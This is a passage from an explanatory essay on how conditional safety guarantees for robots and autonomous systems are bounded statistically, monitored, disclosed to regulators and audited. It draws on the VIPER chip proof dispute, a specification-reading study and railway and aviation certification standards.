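Suppose a robot runs for 10,000 hours and no assumption fails. If p is the chance of a violation in any hour and the hours are independent, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper limit on the violation rate. A target of one harmful failure per billion hours is 300,000 times lower. Demonstrating that rate by this method would take 3 billion hours without a violation, or about 340 years for 1,000 robots running continuously.

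The same record gives the same limit without any proof. If the robot had no accident in 10,000 hours, its accident rate is at most about 3 per 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The proof helps because engineers can gather evidence for its assumptions elsewhere. For example, a supplier can test brakes thousands of times on a rig. If engineers replace the controller, they can prove the new one safe under the same assumptions and keep the brake measurements, but they would have to start the accident record again. They would still need to check any assumptions that depend on how the controller drives.

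Independence is also a strong condition. Ten thousand flight hours over Oregon are not evidence about dust in Arizona, and a thousand flights on a morning when no crane was present give little information about flying near the next construction site.

### Margins and monitors

Measuring how close an assumption comes to failing is often more useful to an engineer than counting violations. Suppose the wall robot's recorded stops have an average deceleration of 5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The assumed 4 m/s² is then five standard deviations below the average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 3 stops in 10 million fall below the assumed value.

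That figure depends on the shape of the curve in a region where nobody has data. From the average and standard deviation alone, the engineer can prove only that at most 1 stop in 26 falls short. A wet floor would also change the average. Margins are valuable, but calculating one this way means assuming something about the brakes' statistics instead of about the brakes directly.

A margin in the design also makes some violations harmless. If the wall robot brakes when the reading falls to 1 m instead of 0.8 m, it has 0.7 m left after the worst sensor error and delay, so it needs to decelerate at only 2.9 m/s² to avoid the wall. Braking at 3.5 m/s² then violates the original assumption without causing a collision, and the owner can replace the brake pads before braking gets any weaker.

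Monitors act on a different factor. The bound above counts every violation as harmful, but a more exact version is

P(H) ≤ P(V) × P(H | V) + P(H | not V)

Suppose a monitor and its fallback prevent harm in 999 of every 1,000 violations. If the violation rate is at most 3 in 10,000 per hour, the upper limit on the rate of harm falls to 3 in 10 million per hour. This is a large improvement, but it is still 300 times the target of one in a billion.

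Engineers would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to show with 95% confidence that the monitor and fallback fail at most once in 1,000 violations. They can stage these trials instead of waiting for real faults. Taylor and colleagues built a tool, Avis, that makes sensors fail in simulation, especially when the drone switches flight modes. It found ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two of which developers have confirmed. But Avis covers only "clean" failures, in which a sensor stops and reports that it has failed. The lidar on Amazon's drones kept supplying wrong readings, so 3,000 successful trials with clean failures would have given little protection.

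Fallbacks also depend on assumptions. ArduPilot's return flight needed accurate altitude, and the MK30's evasive descent needed free space below. Restarting the computer, another common fallback, would have helped in only 4 of the 55 incidents in Prokop's dataset. NASA therefore requires more than a restart for spacecraft that carry people, including detection of critical software faults in flight and a way to override the automation manually.

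### Data for a real rate

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for formally verified robots in use. Huang and colleagues' survey of deployed verified software has no category for robots. It compares systems by what their developers proved, how long the programs are and how much work the proofs took, but not by how often the systems fail.

To calculate a rate, an operator would have to record hours of use, every detected violation and what happened next. Hours should be split by conditions, since an hour in an empty field does not test an assumption about cranes. Imagine a fleet with the following record over a million hours:

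| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Violation logged | 3 | 197 |
| No violation logged | 1 | All other hours |

If each violation counts as one hour, the detected violation rate is 2 per 10,000 hours. About 1.5% of the violations led to a collision, although with only three collisions the true share could be between 0.3% and 4.3%. The collision without a logged violation deserves the closest study, because either a monitor missed a violation, the proof depends on something not on the list, or the proof is wrong.

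In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose a way to feed such records back into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that must not lose the ability to detect obstacles. For each critical component, engineers calculate the highest failure rate that would keep the probability of this hazard below 1 in 10 million per hour. If the rate observed in use is higher, they can follow a link from the component to the part of the safety case that they need to revisit.

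The method exposes a wrong figure more easily than it confirms a right one. In the example, engineers assume that the control system fails 4 times in 10 trillion hours, and about 34 failures in that time would be tolerable. One failure in a few million hours would cast serious doubt on the assumption, but confirming that the rate is within the tolerable limit would take about 880 billion hours without a failure.

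Even the flight hours of Amazon's drones are missing from the public record. Amazon passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had published no newer total when FLYING reported on a drone that clipped an internet cable in Texas in November 2025. Investigators have documented the two collisions with the crane almost to the second, but nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate without the number of flights.

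## How to state a conditional guarantee to a regulator

Most regulators and customers don't read the proof. They read a short claim about it in an application or a sales brochure, which can easily omit the theorem's assumptions. This happened with VIPER, a British microprocessor that its sellers advertised in the 1980s as proved correct. The resulting dispute led to a lawsuit.

### What had been proved about VIPER

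Three designers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, created VIPER as a simple chip for uses where a computer error could kill people. Proof had official support at the time. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that a government advisory council suggested in 1986 that proof should eventually become compulsory for any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

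Promotional material for VIPER offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn, who had carried out the machine-checked proofs herself, objected to such claims in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*.

The designers described the chip at four levels. The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on memory and the registers, the processor's small internal stores. The major-state machine splits each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading from memory. The block model describes the main components and how they connect, and the gate-level design describes the circuit in enough detail to manufacture it. Brock and Hunt reviewed the links between these levels for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991).

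| Link | Work done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Any check of the arithmetic, which both levels represent by the same unexamined expression |
| Top level to block model | Partial proof of over 7 million steps | The final comparison, which the designers made informally |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

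RSRE called its simulation method "intelligent exhaustion". It compares the gates with the block model and saves work by marking irrelevant inputs as unknown. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so a single test with the other input unknown covers two cases. The method is as good as testing every input if the test patterns cover all cases, but RSRE never proved that they did.

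Intelligent exhaustion also works badly for arithmetic. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore simulated VIPER's arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

The top-level specification had gaps too. It omits external resets and a safety feature that stops VIPER if its memory takes too long to respond. Cohn's work on the block model had to assume that neither resets nor these stops occur. The specification also defines addition on bit patterns without establishing which numbers they represent. A pattern of 32 ones can mean −1 or 4,294,967,295, so a programmer could not prove from the specification that a VIPER program adds signed numbers correctly.

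Cohn found several errors in the models. In the major-state machine, the check for illegal instructions applied to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. John Cullyer, who led the design team, had earlier proved this machine correct by hand, and Cohn's discovery invalidated his proof. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, probably because the manufacturers worked from different documents. Cohn asked how much extra security a proof about a model provides if errors in the model don't carry over to the chip.

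### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, held a licence to sell VIPER's software tools. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a *Computer Weekly* article in which Charter claimed it had not seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, about a year after RSRE received them. The article also reported that Teknis, an Australian company, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Teknis was building VIPER into a A$12 million control system for railway signals and crossings, and had worked with the chip for 18 months before it heard of the criticism.

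Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, which the ministry contested. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. The claim may explain only part of Charter's losses. MacKenzie notes that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses and that customers preferred processors they already knew.

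The ministry gave its defence to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1991). It acknowledged that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but stressed that nobody had found an error in the design and that no other commercial microprocessor had been tested as rigorously. It added that none of its own safety-critical systems used the chip at the time.

The ministry may well have been right about the testing, but the advertisement was still wrong, because RSRE had not shown that its VIPER simulations covered every case. A proof does not have to be fully formal, and most mathematical proofs are not, but it does have to cover every case.

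Cohn recommended that any claim of verification state how detailed the verified model is, which behaviour it leaves out and what it assumes. An accurate advertisement could have stated that a computer had checked the sequence of steps VIPER takes for each instruction, but not its arithmetic, and that RSRE had simulated the gates but had not proved them correct. Teknis would then have known what to ask before it began.

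### Reading a formal specification

A precise statement helps only if its readers can tell whether it states the right property. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people using signal temporal logic, a language that expresses what must be true and when. For example, G[0,7](d > 0.3) means that d stays above 0.3 from time 0 to time 7.

The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that blue's plan had to meet. They had to choose one of three answers:

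- every plan that meets the specification wins,
- no plan can meet it,
- some plan meets it and still loses.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Because half of the specifications were valid, a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to accept specifications, so most of their errors were the dangerous kind, accepting a specification that allowed blue to lose. They misjudged such specifications more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allows.

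It made no significant difference whether participants saw a formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree, though they preferred the English. Rewriting a specification in plain words is therefore not enough.

Everyone in the experiment got the same introduction and practice questions with feedback, so it did not test the effect of training. Participants who were already more familiar with formal methods scored better, but the correlation was weak (0.279, where 1 is perfect). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which short courses helped people read a formal notation but not interpret it correctly, while years of experience did help.

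The study is a good reason to test whether reviewers can spot a bad specification, even though its game with small cash prizes is a poor stand-in for certification, where specialists have more time and can consult one another. Siu and colleagues found almost no such tests. Of 25 papers that claimed people could interpret their formal specifications, none had tested the specifications on anyone but the authors.

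One proposal is to show reviewers example runs next to the specification. A useful example for a regulator is a bad outcome that the specification allows. The proof about the model racing car covers only 7 seconds, so the car can meet the specification and still be 0.35 m from a wall and heading straight for it when the 7 seconds end. At 2.4 m/s, it would hit the wall about 0.15 seconds later.

### What existing rules require

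Aviation already has rules for proofs about software. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts the main standards for aviation software to formal methods. The group that drafted it had described its proposals a year earlier. According to Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, developers should

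- use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning,
- justify that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false,
- describe and justify every assumption, for instance about the computer or the range of the data.

Under the proposals, if engineers translate a plain-language requirement into a formula, somebody also has to confirm that the formula is at least as strict as the original. Testing the finished program remains compulsory, however much the developers prove.

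These rules would have exposed most of the gaps in VIPER's proof, but they would not have helped much with the 737 MAX. They apply to software, and the assumption that pilots would respond within seconds was part of the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. In 2020, after the two crashes, the US Congress required airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.

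Railway signalling has more detailed rules on who must know about an assumption. Under the European standard EN 50129, in the edition from the Dutch standards body NEN (2018), a supplier must list its product's "safety-related application conditions". These are the assumptions and conditions that must hold when somebody installs the product in a larger system. Each condition has to

- have its own identifier,
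- refer to at least one hazard that could follow from breaking it,
- name who has to meet it, such as an installer or a maintenance team,
- make sense without documents that this person cannot obtain.

A company that builds the product into its own system must either show that each condition is met or pass it on to the next user. Conditions that matter for continued safe operation must reach the train operator or maintainer. The operator's plan must also include monitoring to check that the original assumptions remain true in use.

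BSI's *Railway Application* (2026) contains the new edition of EN 50129, published in May 2026. The main changes it lists concern qualification tests, software tools and cybersecurity. Conflicting national standards can remain in force until the end of May 2029.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, has a similar arrangement. A supplier may develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed for assumed requirements, and the company that installs it must check that those requirements hold in the actual car. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check during operation whether a claim in the safety case is still true.

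### A one-page statement for the racing car

A guarantee statement could combine these requirements with Cohn's advice. The example below covers the ten racing-car controllers that Ivanov and colleagues had verified by 2020.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property proved | The car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds |
| Model | Equations for steering, a hallway with one right-angled turn, and an ideal laser scanner with 21 rays, read ten times a second |
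| Bad outcome the property allows | The car hits a wall just after the 7 seconds end |
| Monitor | None |
| Action if an assumption fails | None; the proof does not cover braking |
| Residual risk | 10 crashes in 100 test runs with most reflective surfaces covered, and 36 in 100 with them uncovered; breaches of the 0.3 m limit not counted |
| The claim is void if | Anyone changes the network, scanner or speed; the car starts outside the 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway; or the hallway contains people, objects or reflective surfaces |

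The second half of the page lists the assumptions. The last column is borrowed from the railway standard.

| Assumption | Evidence | Who must keep it true |
|---|---|---|
| The car never slips sideways | No significant loss of accuracy at these speeds | Maintainer (tyres) and operator (floor) |
| The throttle is constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s | The experimenters controlled it | Operator |
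| The hallway has the stated dimensions | They matched the real hallway | Operator |
| Every ray returns the true distance, up to 5 m | Over 90% of unreflected rays came within 5 cm of the prediction | Operator (surfaces) and maintainer (scanner) |

The evidence for the assumption in the last row is weak because the proof needs all 21 rays to be right, while the evidence is about single rays. If each ray independently had a 90% chance of being within 5 cm, all 21 would be within 5 cm in only 11% of scans. The evidence also leaves out reflected rays. The car still usually drove safely in the covered hallway, so it evidently tolerates small errors, but the theorem doesn't establish how large they can be.

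An auditor would probably add a row for the car's computer, which has to produce the same steering angles as the verifier's calculation. Rounding errors can make the two differ, as they did for some image classifiers.

The residual-risk entry may be the most useful to a regulator. If the runs are independent, ten crashes in 100 runs suggest a crash rate of roughly 5% to 18% under the better conditions. That is acceptable for a model car in an empty hallway but far too high for anything that drives near people. For a product with a longer record, the developer could use the risk bound from the previous section for this entry.

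The developer could fill the two entries that read "none" by adding a monitor and a way to stop. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine carry a model of its certified limits, taken from its safety case, and keep checking whether it is still within them. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the machine can detect the failure. It is harder to detect a sensor that reports wrong values on time, which is how the racing car's scanner failed.

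Suppose the car had a perfect monitor and the same brakes as the wall robot in the first section, which slow it by 4 m/s². At 2.4 m/s, it could travel 0.24 m before the next scan and would then need 0.72 m to stop. The monitor would therefore have to raise the alarm while the car still had almost 1 m of clear floor ahead, but the proof allows the car to come within 0.3 m of a wall. A developer would need a new proof with a wider margin to claim that the car stops safely after a fault.

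### Approving a use in a place

The statement makes it natural to license the car for particular surroundings. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) recommend approving specific uses in specific contexts, and revising the list of approvals as evidence comes in. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug first for limited uses and later for wider ones.

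One example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its radio connection. It rarely loses the connection in a suburb, but concrete buildings in a city block the signal more often, so the drone is more likely to come down on top of a delivery robot there. A regulator could approve the drone for suburbs first and allow it in cities only if it lands on rooftops.

Engineers would test the system in three stages: first with models and in the laboratory, then in real surroundings under close control, and finally in a monitored release for the approved uses. They could return to an earlier stage at any time. In the middle stage, they would deliberately look for conditions that make the system fail, much as Ivanov and colleagues did when they removed the covers from the reflective surfaces. Based on their results, a regulator might allow further trials in the covered hallway and refuse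 them in the uncovered one.

This approach suits assumptions that vary from place to place, and it gives developers a reason to report problems early, while the design is still easy to change. But it depends on a regulator willing to withdraw an approval, and it gives little protection against a rare failure that does severe harm the first time it happens, such as the release of a virus.

### Long lists, blame and secrets

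A list of assumptions is useful only if it is short enough to read. EN 50129 recommends keeping it to the necessary minimum and warns against conditions that a better design would remove. It also excludes general product information and rules that users must follow anyway. Naming a recipient for each condition further reduces the reading, because a maintenance team, for example, only has to read its own conditions.

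Published proofs currently state too few assumptions, only about four per paper in Li and colleagues' survey. For a large product with parts from many suppliers, though, tracking the conditions can take considerable work, as NEN acknowledges. Such a product needs a database of conditions as well as the one-page statement, and the page should list the conditions whose failure would do the most harm.

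A more serious objection is that disclosure can shift the blame to users. Once a manufacturer has written that its safety claim doesn't hold on a wet floor, it can blame the operator for every accident that happens on a wet floor. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in doing this. A British member of parliament asked the Ministry of Defence to accept full responsibility for harm caused by design errors in the VIPER chip when used in the ministry's own systems. The ministry answered only that it would deal with any such question "in the light of the relevant legal considerations".

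The railway standard offers a partial defence by telling suppliers to avoid conditions that are impossible or unreasonable to apply. A regulator could make this a firm rule by rejecting any condition that its recipient cannot check and act on in time. The assumption that pilots would counter MCAS within seconds would have failed this test, even if the flight manual had described MCAS, because nobody had shown that crews could respond that fast in a realistic emergency.

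Secrecy is easier to deal with, because an assumption usually reveals little about the design. A competitor learns almost nothing from the condition that every laser ray must return the true distance. The evidence may be more sensitive. VIPER's manufacturers treated the gate-level designs as confidential, so the public could not examine the level at which the claim of proof was weakest. A developer could publish the guarantee statement and show the designs and test records to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. Some details may also need protection from attackers, as Cullen and colleagues argue for robustness certificates, but operators still need to know every condition they are supposed to meet.

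### Who checks the statement

Developers know their own systems best but share blind spots with their colleagues, so EN 50129 does not let the designer of a system verify it. For the two most demanding safety levels, the person who judges whether the system is fit for use must not report to the project manager. An independent assessor must come from outside the project team, though not necessarily from outside the company.

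Outside experts did well in the case of VIPER. Cohn published her objections even though RSRE was paying for her work. Brock and Hunt worked for a company developing its own verified processor, and in their report they repeatedly compared VIPER unfavourably with it. A rival's review deserves some suspicion, but according to MacKenzie, Cullyer had written "agreed" next to many of their criticisms in a draft. A competitor has the knowledge and the motive to find gaps, and the developer can answer any unfair criticism.

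Regulators can demand evidence, but they can only examine what reaches the right people. The FAA's flight-control specialists may never have learned that Boeing had raised the limit on MCAS. Most regulators probably employ few people who can judge a formal specification, and Siu and colleagues' results suggest that hiring people who know the notation would not be enough.

Dividing the work seems better than choosing a single auditor. Checking the proof is the easiest part to hand over, because a computer can do it. Cohn mentions plans for a standard proof format, so that one laboratory could check another's proofs mechanically. An independent test centre could measure brakes and sensors on a vehicle it picks itself. Verification specialists and people who know the place where the machine will operate could work together to look for bad outcomes that the specification allows. The operator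 would keep the log of violations.

The auditors' findings also have to reach the people who rely on the claim. Charter says it went on selling VIPER tools for about a year after RSRE received Cohn's report. A regulator could require the developer, as a condition of the licence, to send each audit report to its customers and the regulator on the same day.
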